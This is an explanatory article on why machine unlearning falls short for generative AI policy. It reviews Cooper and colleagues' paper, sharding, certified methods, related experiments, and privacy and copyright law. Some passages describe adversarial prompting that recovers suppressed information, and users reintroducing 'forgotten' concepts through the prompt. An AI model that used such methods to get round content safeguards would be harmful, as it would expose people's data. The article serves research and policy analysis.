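# Solon Barocas and coauthors on why machine unlearning falls short for generative AI policy

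## What is machine unlearning, and what is this paper about?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods that aim to undo the effect of specific training data on a machine-learning model or, in a broader recent usage, to stop a model from producing specific content. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue that these are different goals and that achieving one does not ensure the other. A model retrained without certain data may still produce content that resembles it, and the data may still influence a model that rarely produces such content. They therefore do not consider unlearning a general-purpose way to meet the requirements of privacy, copyright or safety policy.

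### Why a model is not a database

A hospital can delete one patient's row from a database without touching the others, but a model trained on the same records has no such row to delete. During training, a program shows the model small batches of examples and, after each batch, slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. Each change builds on the earlier ones, so whatever the model took from one patient is mixed into numbers that also reflect everyone else. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) pointed out that no efficient method existed for measuring what a single example had contributed to a complex model's parameters. Without that measurement, nobody can subtract the contribution afterwards.

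European privacy law made this a practical problem for computer scientists. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, contains a right to erasure. Under *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, an organisation that controls personal data must erase it "without undue delay" when the person concerned asks and one of several grounds applies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists those grounds in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*; they include withdrawn consent, unlawful processing, and data that the organisation no longer needs. What the GDPR requires of a model already trained on the data is a separate legal question.

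According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang introduced the concept. Their method summarizes the training data in a small number of sums, and the learning algorithm uses only those sums. Deleting an example then means correcting a few sums and updating the model from them. This works when the sums the algorithm needs are determined in advance. Neural networks do not train that way, because each step depends on the results of earlier steps.

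Ginart, Guan and colleagues took up the problem in *Making AI Forget You* (2019) after UK Biobank emailed one of them that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted researchers to use their data. The Biobank holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, and researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on those records.

### The formal definition

Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the exact list of examples whose influence the model should lose. The natural point of comparison is a model trained from the start on $D \setminus F$, meaning everything in $D$ except $F$. Training involves chance, though. The order of the examples varies from run to run, and two runs on identical data give different parameters. The definition therefore compares the whole spread of models that each procedure could produce. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: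 The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, define exact unlearning as

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F}),$$

where $\Theta_D$ is the model trained on all the data, $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ is the model trained without the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over possible models.

Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions lie within some stated distance of each other. One common way to measure this comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect a result. Write $\Theta'$ for the unlearned model. For every set $S$ of possible models,

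$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_{D \setminus F} \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer could hardly tell the unlearned model from a retrained one; at zero the definition becomes exact.

The definition puts no condition on what the model outputs. Ginart and colleagues noted early on that an operation that printed the entire dataset in the clear could still count as supporting deletion, since deletion and privacy are different properties. Good outputs also don't prove that the definition holds. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that two models can agree on any finite set of prompts without having the same distribution.

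### Methods for removal

**Retraining from scratch** trivially satisfies the definition. The developer deletes the forget set from the training data, discards the old model and trains a new one. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" (Cooper and colleagues keep the quotation marks, for reasons explained below). It removes information from the dataset, which behaves like a database, but not from the old model, which is replaced. For today's largest models, the computing cost is often prohibitive.

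**Structural removal** makes retraining faster by planning for deletions before training begins. The literature usually calls it exact unlearning, because it keeps the guarantee of full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues designed a version called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), in which the developer splits the data into shards, puts each example in only one shard, and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange nothing during training. Each model then predicts a label for a new input, and the system returns the most common one. When a deletion request arrives, the developer deletes the example from its shard and retrains only that shard's model. The developer also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves the parameters before adding each slice. This saves a little more time, because retraining can resume from the last saved state that predates the deleted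 example.

Suppose there are 20 equal shards. One deletion touches one shard, so the developer retrains 5% of the system. Now suppose that 50 requests come in, spread at random over the data, and the developer handles them as a batch. A given shard escapes any one request with probability 0.95 and escapes all 50 with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08. The developer should therefore expect to retrain about 92% of the shards, and most of the saving is gone. In general, with $N$ examples, $S$ shards and $K$ requests in a batch, the expected number of examples to train on again is

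$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right) - K.$$

A developer who must act on each of 50 requests as it arrives retrains 5% of the system each time, which adds up to two and a half trainings of the whole system. That is more work than handling the requests in one batch, but far less than the 50 complete trainings that an undivided model would need on the same schedule. So the value of sharding depends a good deal on how long the law lets a developer wait.

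Using more shards would make each deletion require less computation, but each model would then learn from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues measured this trade-off with 20 shards of 50 slices each. SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. Results were worse on ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 categories of photograph. SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of images whose correct label was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Across their experiments, the speed-up from sharding disappeared once there were more than about three requests per shard.

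Starting every shard's model from one already trained on public data could shrink the accuracy loss on hard tasks. In a test with ten shards, the gap in top-five accuracy fell below one percentage point. But sharding doesn't make it easier to delete an example from that shared starting model, where much of the learning happened.

Work on sharding continues, still largely on classifiers. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, applies it to image networks that must forget a whole category. Cooper and colleagues see two obstacles to using sharding for generative AI. A developer has to adopt the sharded design before training, so nobody can add it to an already trained model such as Meta's Llama 3. Retraining models of that size is also very expensive, even with the savings from sharding.

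**Approximate removal** skips the retraining and adjusts the existing parameters towards where retraining would have put them. One method that Bourtoule and colleagues discuss takes a single corrective step, calculated from the curvature of the training error around the current parameters, and adds random noise to mask what remains of the deleted example. For simple models, such as linear regression, mathematicians can prove how close the result comes to retraining. Neural networks used in practice often break the assumptions behind these proofs. When they do, the method may still work reasonably well, but the guarantee no longer holds. Bourtoule and colleagues rejected the approach for their own purposes because it limits a deleted example's influence without guaranteeing that the influence is zero.

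### Methods for suppression

Suppression leaves the influence of the training data alone and works on what reaches the user. Many of these methods train the model further. Xu and colleagues describe the usual recipe as minimising a weighted sum,

$$\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega,$$

in which $L_f$ is low when the model does badly on the target content, $L_r$ is low when it still does well on everything else, and $\Omega$ penalises parameters that stray far from the original ones. The weights $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_r$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. The simplest choice of $L_f$ gives gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse: the developer changes the parameters so that the model's error on the forget examples goes up.

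Other methods train the model to prefer a refusal or an "I don't know" over the unwanted answer. Some scramble the model's internal activity on a topic until its answers carry no information. Model editing overwrites a single association, so that a question about a person or a fact gets a different answer. None of these methods requires comparing the result with a model trained without the data.

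Filters leave the model unchanged. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the molecular formula of the smallpox virus. The model may well generate the formula, but an output filter then recognises and withholds it. An input filter would catch the question before it reached the model. A developer can also use a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to tell the model to avoid a subject. Filters are often machine-learning models themselves and make mistakes, and system prompts work unevenly. Cooper and colleagues accept that suppression can make unwanted outputs rarer, but they argue that it cannot guarantee the model will never produce them.

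### Three kinds of information

Which method could work depends on what somebody wants gone, and here Cooper and colleagues distinguish three targets.

*Observed information* is data the model was trained on. Suppose the training data include a sentence saying that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a birthday party this Thursday, and another saying that Susan lives in Philadelphia. Both sentences are observed information, and so is any detail in them, such as Susan's name.

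*Latent information* never appeared in the training data, but someone can derive it from patterns that the model learned. For example, if the training data includes the facts that Carlos is attending a party and that the party is in Philadelphia on Thursday, someone could infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia that day. This inference may be false, since Carlos might join the party by video call.

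*Higher-order concepts* are complex combinations of observed and latent information, such as "Spiderman", Cubism, and the ability to reason mathematically. Cooper and colleagues concede that the line between these concepts and ordinary latent information is somewhat arbitrary, and they do not try to draw it.

Removal acts directly only on observed information, because only that information is in the dataset. Deleting the sentence about Susan's address may make the inference about Carlos impossible, but it may not if another sentence places Susan in Philadelphia. For a concept such as "Spiderman", it is unclear which examples a developer should delete. Developers can at least try suppression on all three targets, with varying success.

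### How the word widened, and whether it should have

Early work on unlearning mostly concerned classifiers, which output a label or a score. Generative models output text and images that can reproduce a person's data or a protected character. People who wanted data removed from the training set now also wanted it kept out of the outputs, and researchers began to propose unlearning as a way to address copyright disputes and dangerous knowledge as well as privacy requests. Cooper and colleagues searched for preprints on unlearning or model forgetting and found 810 by 4 December 2024, 428 of them from that year alone. Only 106 mentioned the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts.

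Cooper and colleagues say that suppression arguably has nothing to do with unlearning and looks more like alignment, the training that steers a model towards approved behaviour. They still follow common usage and treat both removal and suppression as unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a defined forget set, judged against retraining without it, and give everything else a different name. In their best example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and that company demands that the developer unlearn them. If the developer trains the model to refuse every question in that dataset, the model will pass a test made up only of those questions but keep any general mathematical skill it gained from the solutions. The formal definition requires removing that skill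 too, to the extent that a retrained model would lack it. Yoon and colleagues add that many benchmarks reward this kind of refusal because they count a low match with the correct answer as success, although a retrained model would often get the answer partly right.

One reply is to keep the broad word and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, as long as each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and a matching test. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, similarly separate three senses of the word by whose needs each could serve. Meanwhile, use of the word keeps spreading, and Xu and colleagues now extend unlearning to the stored memories and search indexes of AI agents, with separate terms for deleting a record, suppressing a response and changing a model's parameters.

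Both camps agree that suppression is not removal, but they disagree about whether a retrained model is the right standard for judging unlearning. Yoon and colleagues think it is. If the retrained model still produces the unwanted content from other, permitted data, they consider the unlearning successful and the complaint to be about something else. Cooper and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks because that content is what many people who ask for unlearning object to. The stricter definition would make research papers easier to compare, but it would help judges and regulators less. Companies will keep using the word broadly, so judges and regulators will have to ask each time whether the company retrained anything.

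### The paper and its authors

The paper grew out of discussions around a workshop held by GenLaw, a research initiative on generative AI and law. A. Feder Cooper and Katherine Lee led the work. The first version, in December 2024, had 35 authors and the subtitle "Lessons for Generative AI Policy, Research, and Practice". The October 2025 revision has 37 authors, drops "Practice" from the subtitle and moves the formal definitions of the three kinds of information to an appendix. It also lists five "mismatches" between what unlearning methods do and what people want from them, up from four. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for its 2025 position-paper track and gave it an oral presentation.

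Computer scientists wrote the paper with legal scholars, including Pamela Samuelson, Mark Lemley and James Grimmelmann. Two of the computer scientists, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Nicolas Papernot, had helped design SISA, so some of the criticism comes from people who have built removal methods.

Solon Barocas, who studies fairness and accountability in machine learning, is the twenty-first of the paper's 37 authors, who make the whole argument jointly. His most closely related work is *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, a 2024 paper led by Hanna Wallach that he wrote with several of the same coauthors, including Cooper. Cooper and colleagues cite it on how hard it is to measure anything reliably in a generative model's open-ended outputs. This matters for unlearning because developers mostly check whether suppression has worked by prompting the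 model and reading its outputs.

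## Why does unlearning not reliably remove information from a model?

Cooper and colleagues answer this question with their five "mismatches" between what unlearning methods do and what people want. They argue mostly from examples and from how the methods work. Several experiments published in 2026 make it possible to test parts of the argument.

### The five mismatches

The first mismatch is that suppressing information doesn't replace removing it, because the data can still affect the model's other answers. If a law requires a developer to remove a document from the training data, training the model to refuse questions about the document would probably not satisfy the law, however reliable the refusals were. Suppression could be enough for a law that requires only that users never see the document. Cooper and colleagues add that it may also matter how someone got the information out, for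 example whether they had to use the model in an unusual, adversarial way.

The second is that removal doesn't guarantee suppression. Suppose a developer deletes one phone number from the training data and retrains. The new model still learns what phone numbers look like from the many others in the data, so it may produce the deleted one anyway. This is a fairly weak example on its own, because anyone typing digits at random could produce the same number, and it does little harm until someone connects it to its owner.

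"Spiderman" is a harder case. A developer who wants an image model to stop drawing him could delete every copyrighted picture of the character, but the model could still learn his appearance from photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. The developer could also delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but the model would lose a great deal that nobody wanted to remove. Cooper and colleagues see no obviously right place to stop between these extremes. This also makes retraining a less clear standard for judging other methods, because two developers who draw the line in different places will end up with different retrained models, and an unlearning method might match one but not the other.

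Third, a model's outputs depend on the prompt as well as the parameters, so they are an imperfect way to judge an unlearning method. Cooper and colleagues imagine a developer who deletes all of the data about one person, $p_0$, and then retrains the model on data about similar people, $p_1$ to $p_n$. A user enters $p_0$'s address and demographic details, which may be public, and asks about $p_0$'s health. The model combines these details with patterns it learned from the other people's data, and its answer reveals $p_0$'s health status.

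A user can also put forgotten knowledge back through the prompt, which *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls "ununlearning". In the paper's example, a model has three concepts: a cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big, striped cat; and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly but has to keep "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Retraining from scratch doesn't help, since a model that has never seen a tiger can learn from the same sentence. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to keep a subject off limits will need filters too.

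Cooper and colleagues treat the two cases as related, but a user who asks about tigers must already know the missing definition and supply it, whereas one who asks about $p_0$ learns something new. Ununlearning therefore matters most when a short description can restore a lot of ability. It matters less for privacy, which Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave out of their argument. Five of the nine people who wrote *UnUnlearning* also coauthored the critique, so *UnUnlearning* isn't independent support for it.

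The fourth mismatch is between outputs and their uses. Someone can put a harmless-looking output to harmful use, and changing the model can't control what people do with its outputs. Cooper and colleagues compare this with research on fairness in criminal justice, citing *Big Data's Disparate Impact* by Barocas and Andrew Selbst, among other work. In that setting, a model that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, the distribution of its scores across a population, and a magistrate's use of a score in a bail decision are three distinct things. Cooper and colleagues call their point obvious, and it is hard to dispute. But it applies to any safeguard built into a model, so it counts against unlearning only where someone has promised that unlearning will prevent misuse.

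Finally, unlearning has side effects. Removing facts from the training data may change how the model answers questions about seemingly unrelated facts. Suppression is also likely to affect outputs that the developer wanted to keep, in ways that are hard to predict. At the extreme, a developer could make unlearning succeed by removing or suppressing so much that the model no longer produces anything useful.

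### Does removing data change what a model produces?

Testing whether a model still produces similar content after a deletion takes a lot of computation, because each deletion normally requires training a new model. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoided most of this computation. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, starting from random noise. They built each generator as an ensemble of separately trained models and averaged the models' predictions at every step. Each item of training data went to only some of the models. To delete an item, they switched off every model that had been trained on it. The deletion is exact, as in SISA, but requires no retraining.

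The difficulty is to delete one item without losing another. Dai and Gifford assign each item to its own combination of models, and all the combinations are the same size. Suppose there are four models and six items, and each item goes to a different pair of models. If item A goes to models 1 and 2, deleting it leaves models 3 and 4, and every other item went to at least one of those. With $n$ models (an even number) and each item assigned to half of them, the number of items that an ensemble can handle is

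$$\binom{n}{n/2}.$$

For 20 models this comes to 184,756, more than the number of images in the largest dataset they used. But the guarantee covers only one deletion at a time. If item B went to models 3 and 4, deleting both A and B would leave no models. The design is therefore better suited to research than to a company that regularly receives deletion requests.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. They generated sample images from each ensemble, then regenerated each sample from the same random noise with each deletable item removed in turn, and recorded the largest change that any single deletion caused. On average, this largest change shrank as the training set grew. The pattern also held when an "item" meant all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist, although they tested artists on only two of the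 24 ensembles. One ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture whose closest match in the training data was a painting by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works hardly changed the picture.

The ensemble design might have caused this pattern, so Dai and Gifford repeated the test with ordinary models at a small scale. They trained 1,282 diffusion models on handwritten digits: one on 256 images, one on 1,024, and 1,280 on one of those two sets with a single image left out. Leaving out an image again had a smaller effect in the larger set. The effect of a deletion also fell as the dataset grew when they kept the deleted share constant, so the fact that one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset does not fully explain the trend.

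These results support Cooper and colleagues' claim about removal. In the larger datasets, a generated image more often remained closest to the same training item even after Dai and Gifford had deleted it. A developer could fully honour an artist's request and the model could still produce pictures resembling the artist's work. But the results also make the problem look less serious for most people, because if deleting someone's photographs leaves an image unchanged, those photographs probably contributed very little to it.

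Memorised items are an important exception. Dai and Gifford measured typical behaviour, but they cite earlier research in which image generators trained on about a billion images produced near-identical copies of training images roughly once in a million samples. Deleting a memorised image could well change such an output. Dai and Gifford also didn't test language models, the removal of many related items at once, or commercial models, some of which were trained on thousands of times more images than their largest ensemble. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes it as an open question whether language models behave the same way.

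Dai and Gifford suspect that deleting a single image matters so little because large datasets are repetitive, so the model can learn the same things from other images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested the effect of repetition by adding altered copies of chosen images to small datasets. They deleted a chosen image, retrained from scratch and tried to reconstruct the image from the new model. The reconstruction still looked very much like the deleted image when altered copies remained in the data, but bore little resemblance to it when there were none. They found a similar pattern in language models of up to 3 billion parameters when paraphrases of a deleted answer remained in the data. For these models, they tested only methods that need less compute, because retraining would have required too much.

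Xu, Zhang and their coauthors conclude that even retraining can fail to unlearn. By the formal definition, retraining didn't fail in their experiment, because the altered copies were never in the forget set. The experiment does show how much unlearning depends on someone choosing the right forget set, a difficulty that Cooper and colleagues describe with "Spiderman".

*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) helps somewhat with that choice. The developer specifies one kind of data to forget and another to preserve, and the method selects which examples to delete. To reach the same target, it needed 15% to 38% fewer deletions than random removal on varied real data, and up to 72% fewer on artificial data. But the developer still has to decide which data counts as the kind to forget. This is fairly easy for spam messages, one of the test cases, while for "Spiderman"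 it is most of the difficulty.

### Does suppressed information stay hidden?

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested suppression using TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are invented, the researchers know exactly where a model learned about them. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on all 200 authors, then applied six unlearning methods to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Four methods changed the model through further training, and two worked through the prompt without changing the model.

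The benchmark's standard score measures how closely the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors matches that of a model trained only on the other authors, with scores near 1 indicating a close match. With two authors to forget, three of the four methods that changed the model scored between 0.919 and 0.999, and the fourth scored 0.765. The two prompt-based methods scored much lower, falling almost to zero with 20 authors to forget. One of them also had the kind of side effect that Cooper and colleagues warn about, scoring about 0.23 on knowledge that the model should have kept, while the other five methods scored between 0.44 and 0.53.

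Gupta and colleagues then tried harder to recover the forgotten information from the four models that had received further training. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the answers revealed at least some of it, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning.

The gap between the two tests is large, but the exact rates are uncertain. They come from 40 questions about two authors, and another language model classified which answers were leaks. A person who checked ten of those classifications agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the model had counted a wrong answer as a leak.

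A larger problem is that the study doesn't include a comparison with a model that had never learned about these authors. Such a model would get some answers right by guessing. In Gupta and colleagues' main example, a model correctly answers that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which isn't hard to guess from the name. Other answers are much harder to explain by guessing. One model repeated, word for word, an invented sentence about how an author's parents had shaped his writing style. Some influence of the training data clearly survived, though the study can't show how much. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) is similarly modest, describing the finding as a gap between seeming to forget something and resisting its recovery.

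The study supports Cooper and colleagues' claims that suppression can leave the influence of the training data in the model, and that good answers to a fixed set of questions are poor evidence about what the parameters still contain. The study also suggests that ordinary users would rarely come across the information. When the researchers asked the same models plain questions in seven other languages, only 2.95% of the answers leaked anything, although they measured leaks differently in that test. A company worried about accidental disclosure might accept that rate, but it would do little to reassure someone whose data a determined stranger wants to find.

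### What a formal guarantee can settle

If testing outputs is unreliable, a developer could instead use certified unlearning, which tries to prove something about the model's parameters. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents a method that needs no special assumptions about the shape of the model's training error. Sanmi Koyejo, who coauthored that paper, also worked on the critique.

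In one version of the method, the developer first scales down the model's list of parameters if its overall length exceeds a set limit. The developer then continues training on the retained data only, using the update

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\left(\Pi_C(g_t) + \lambda x_t\right) + \xi_{t+1}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the parameters after $t$ training steps, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which determines the direction of the next step. $\Pi_C$ shortens the gradient if it is longer than $C$, $\gamma$ sets the size of the step, $\lambda$ pulls the parameters towards zero, and $\xi_{t+1}$ is random noise.

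The limit on length restricts how far apart the original model and a model trained without the forget set can be at the start, and the noise blurs the remaining difference. After enough steps, an observer who sees the result can hardly tell which model the process began with. Koloskova and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ in the definition of approximate unlearning, so any outcome is at most about 2.7 times as likely from one starting model as from the other, apart from an allowance of 1 in 100,000. The retrained model, put through the same noisy steps, is only a theoretical comparison, so the developer never has to train it.

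For a listed forget set, this guarantee answers the objection that suppression leaves the data's influence in place, because the developer can state a limit on any influence that remains. It also removes part of the difficulty of judging a model by its outputs. A model's answers depend on its parameters and the prompt, so a limit that holds for the parameters holds for the answers to every possible prompt, including prompts nobody tested.

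Koloskova and colleagues' method doesn't help with the other problems. At best, it gives the developer something close to a retrained model, and a retrained model can still draw "Spiderman" from photographs of costumes or infer $p_0$'s health from data about similar people. Koloskova and colleagues say that their method is for specific training examples, not concepts. It also doesn't affect what people do with the outputs.

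The method may be hard to use on large models. Koloskova and colleagues tested it on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, and on a few new layers added to a larger image model whose other layers had learned only from public data. On the 20,000-parameter network, the method reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. With the larger image model, the saving was about 10% or less. The language model that Gupta and colleagues tested has roughly 150,000 times as many parameters as the 20,000-parameter network, and Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up will be difficult.

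Unlearning methods that come with a guarantee can have worse side effects than those without one. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) tested a certified method that adds noise to every parameter at every step, so the total disturbance grows with the size of the model. A small image classifier's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover after 300 steps of ordinary training. The certificate guarantees only that the unlearned model is hard to distinguish from the comparison model, which can be true even when both are useless.

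Dolgova and Stich also explain why a guarantee that holds for every possible starting model requires either a lot of computation or a loss of accuracy. If a few noisy steps produced nearly the same good model from any starting point, a developer could retrain from random parameters just as quickly. Their version adds noise to one block of parameters at a time, which greatly reduces the loss of accuracy on two small image datasets. However, its guarantee covers only cases where the original and retrained models are within a certain distance of each other, and Dolgova and Stich estimated that distance in their experiments but did not prove it.

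## Can unlearning satisfy privacy and copyright law?

The answer depends on what the law requires, and a single privacy complaint can include several demands. A person may want a developer to delete their data from the training set, stop the model from revealing the data in its outputs, or stop it from making inferences about them. Cooper and colleagues treat these as separate goals because different methods suit each one.

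### Three privacy goals

Deleting someone's training data requires removing its influence from the model, either by retraining from scratch or by using a sharded design such as SISA. If the person objects that they never consented, removal could fully resolve the complaint. The new model might still infer things about them, but only from data that other people had agreed to share and details that a user typed in. A filter would be the wrong remedy because the company would still be using the data.

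Preventing outputs that reveal information about a person requires suppression, through either further training or a filter. Suppression can also block outputs that draw on data the developer failed to find, and outputs that merely resemble the deleted data.

Developers also have to suppress inferences, because there is no training example to delete. When a model infers $p_0$'s health from data about similar people, the developer may have been entitled to use all of that data. If the system saves its guess in a customer profile, however, the company can delete it like any other record. Cooper and colleagues note that California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information. A guess can violate someone's privacy even if it is wrong.

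Even a plain deletion request is hard to carry out. Suppose a woman asks the developer of an image model to delete all photographs of her. Deletion laws tend to be written as if a company could look up her account, but training sets are rarely organised by person. The developer has to search for her face with software that makes mistakes, and then decide which pictures count. Portraits of her alone clearly do, but it is less clear whether to include family photographs that also show her brother, or a tourist's picture with her walking past in the background. If the developer deletes only the portraits, her face stays in the data, but deleting every picture she appears in would also remove some that matter to other people.

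Text raises a similar problem. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought together data protection regulators and researchers, including Cooper. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports the researchers' point that people write the same address in many ways, and a developer has to find each version.

The goals can also conflict. A filter that hides the woman's address has to recognise it, so the company may have to keep the address. Cooper and colleagues compare this with a Facebook tool for stopping the spread of intimate images, which required people to upload the images they wanted blocked. A company could store a coded fingerprint instead, but a simple fingerprint would catch only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded description of someone's illness.

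### Deadlines and delisting

Section 1798.130 of California's Civil Code gives companies only 45 days to answer a deletion request, with one possible extension of another 45, and the state's regulations count calendar days. Cooper and colleagues give the deadline as 45 business days, extendable to 90, which would make the basic limit about nine weeks instead of six.

A developer could save up deletion requests for the next scheduled retraining, but the researchers at the roundtable doubted that many would. Deleting a lot of data at once may make the model worse, and companies increasingly update an existing base model instead of training a new one. The researchers agreed that developers weren't yet routinely using retraining or approximate removal to unlearn data; most relied on filters.

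Cooper and colleagues find some legal support for suppression in a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union. EU law already required Google to delist certain links, meaning to omit them from the results of searches for a person's name. The court held that EU law required Google to delist the links on its versions for all EU member states, but not worldwide. Google also had to take measures, where necessary, to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" EU users from reaching the links through such a search.

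The ruling shows that European law sometimes accepts hiding information without deleting it, and that the hiding need not be perfect. But it concerns a search engine's links to pages that other people published, not a developer's choice to train on personal data. It doesn't establish that a filter would satisfy a deletion request made to such a developer.

### Is there personal data inside a model?

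If a trained model contains no personal data, deletion rights may not apply to it. Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in July 2024 that language models contain no personal data, so people could exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain the data through prompts, considering all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

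Under an amendment to California's privacy act, in effect since January 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. Neither the amendment nor the Board's opinion prescribes a method of unlearning, but both make it important to know what someone can get out of a model. Given the results of Gupta and colleagues, a model that rarely leaks anything in answer to plain questions might still fail the Board's test when someone tries harder to extract information.

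In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) propose matching the remedy to the harm. A regulator might order targeted unlearning for a lesser violation and deletion of the whole model, known as algorithmic disgorgement, for a serious one. Companies would handle legally significant requests with exact or certified methods, which leave a record that auditors can check, and use filters for everyday safety. This division makes sense, but so far only the filters are practical for large generative models. Koloskova and colleagues tested their certified method on far smaller networks.

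### Similarity and fair use

US copyright law protects an author's expression, such as the wording of a paragraph or the drawing of a cartoon mouse, but not facts or ideas. A copyright owner who objects to a model's output generally has to show that it is "substantially similar" to the protected expression in the original. The usual tests for this are partly subjective. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), a photographer sued over a Nike picture of Michael Jordan leaping towards a basketball hoop in much the same pose as in his own earlier photograph. He lost because the photographs shared an idea but expressed it differently.

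A program can count matching words or pixels, but it has no formula for deciding which matches concern protected expression. Cooper and colleagues point out that copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one work and not with another. The US copyright in the earliest version of Mickey Mouse, from the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie*, expired at the start of 2024, while later versions remain protected. A perfect filter would have to distinguish the features of each version.

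Fair use is even harder to automate. This defence allows some copying without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the new use and its effect on the market for the original. The same picture of Spiderman could be fair use in a parody and infringement on a T-shirt. The developer cannot tell from the picture which use the customer intends. Removing Spiderman from the training data would therefore prevent lawful uses as well as unlawful ones.

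Removing training data might not even prevent unlawful outputs. Cooper and colleagues' best evidence is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so the model is roughly what Disney would get if another developer deleted all such images and retrained. Yet CommonCanvas can produce a recognisable Mickey when prompted with "Mickey Mouse". It learned his appearance from personal photographs, such as those visitors take at Disney World. The visitors who licensed these photographs had no power to license Disney's character.

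This is a single example, and no court has ruled on the picture, but it does show that the difficulty with Spiderman costumes is real, at least for a character. Holiday snapshots can teach a model what Mickey looks like, but it would learn the exact prose of a 300-page novel only if copies or long quotations remained in the data.

### Retraining as evidence

Developers might also want to use retraining as evidence in court. A copyright owner has to prove copying, and someone who independently creates a similar work doesn't infringe. So a developer could retrain its model without the plaintiff's work, show that the new model still produces something similar, and argue that the work didn't cause the output.

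Cooper and colleagues reject this argument because it is hard to be sure that the new model was trained without the plaintiff's work. The data may still contain other copies of it, or works based on it, some of them lawful. CommonCanvas was trained without unlicensed Disney pictures and still learned Disney's character. The objection matters more because, as Dai and Gifford found, deleting any one item from a large dataset usually changes the outputs very little. If courts accepted the argument, a developer with enough data could use it against almost any plaintiff whose work the model hadn't memorised.

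Conversely, a plaintiff could try to show that the output changes greatly when the developer retrains the model without the work. Cooper and colleagues find this more convincing but still flawed. Because training involves chance, a difference between one original model and one retrained model proves little. Training many models of each kind and comparing the two groups would partly answer this objection, but few plaintiffs could afford it, and someone would still have to judge whether the differences matter for copyright.

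### When is a model itself a copy?

Cooper and colleagues leave aside whether a model's parameters could themselves be an infringing copy. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, a ruling now under appeal. The same month, the English High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The two courts considered different models and evidence, and no US court has yet decided the issue.

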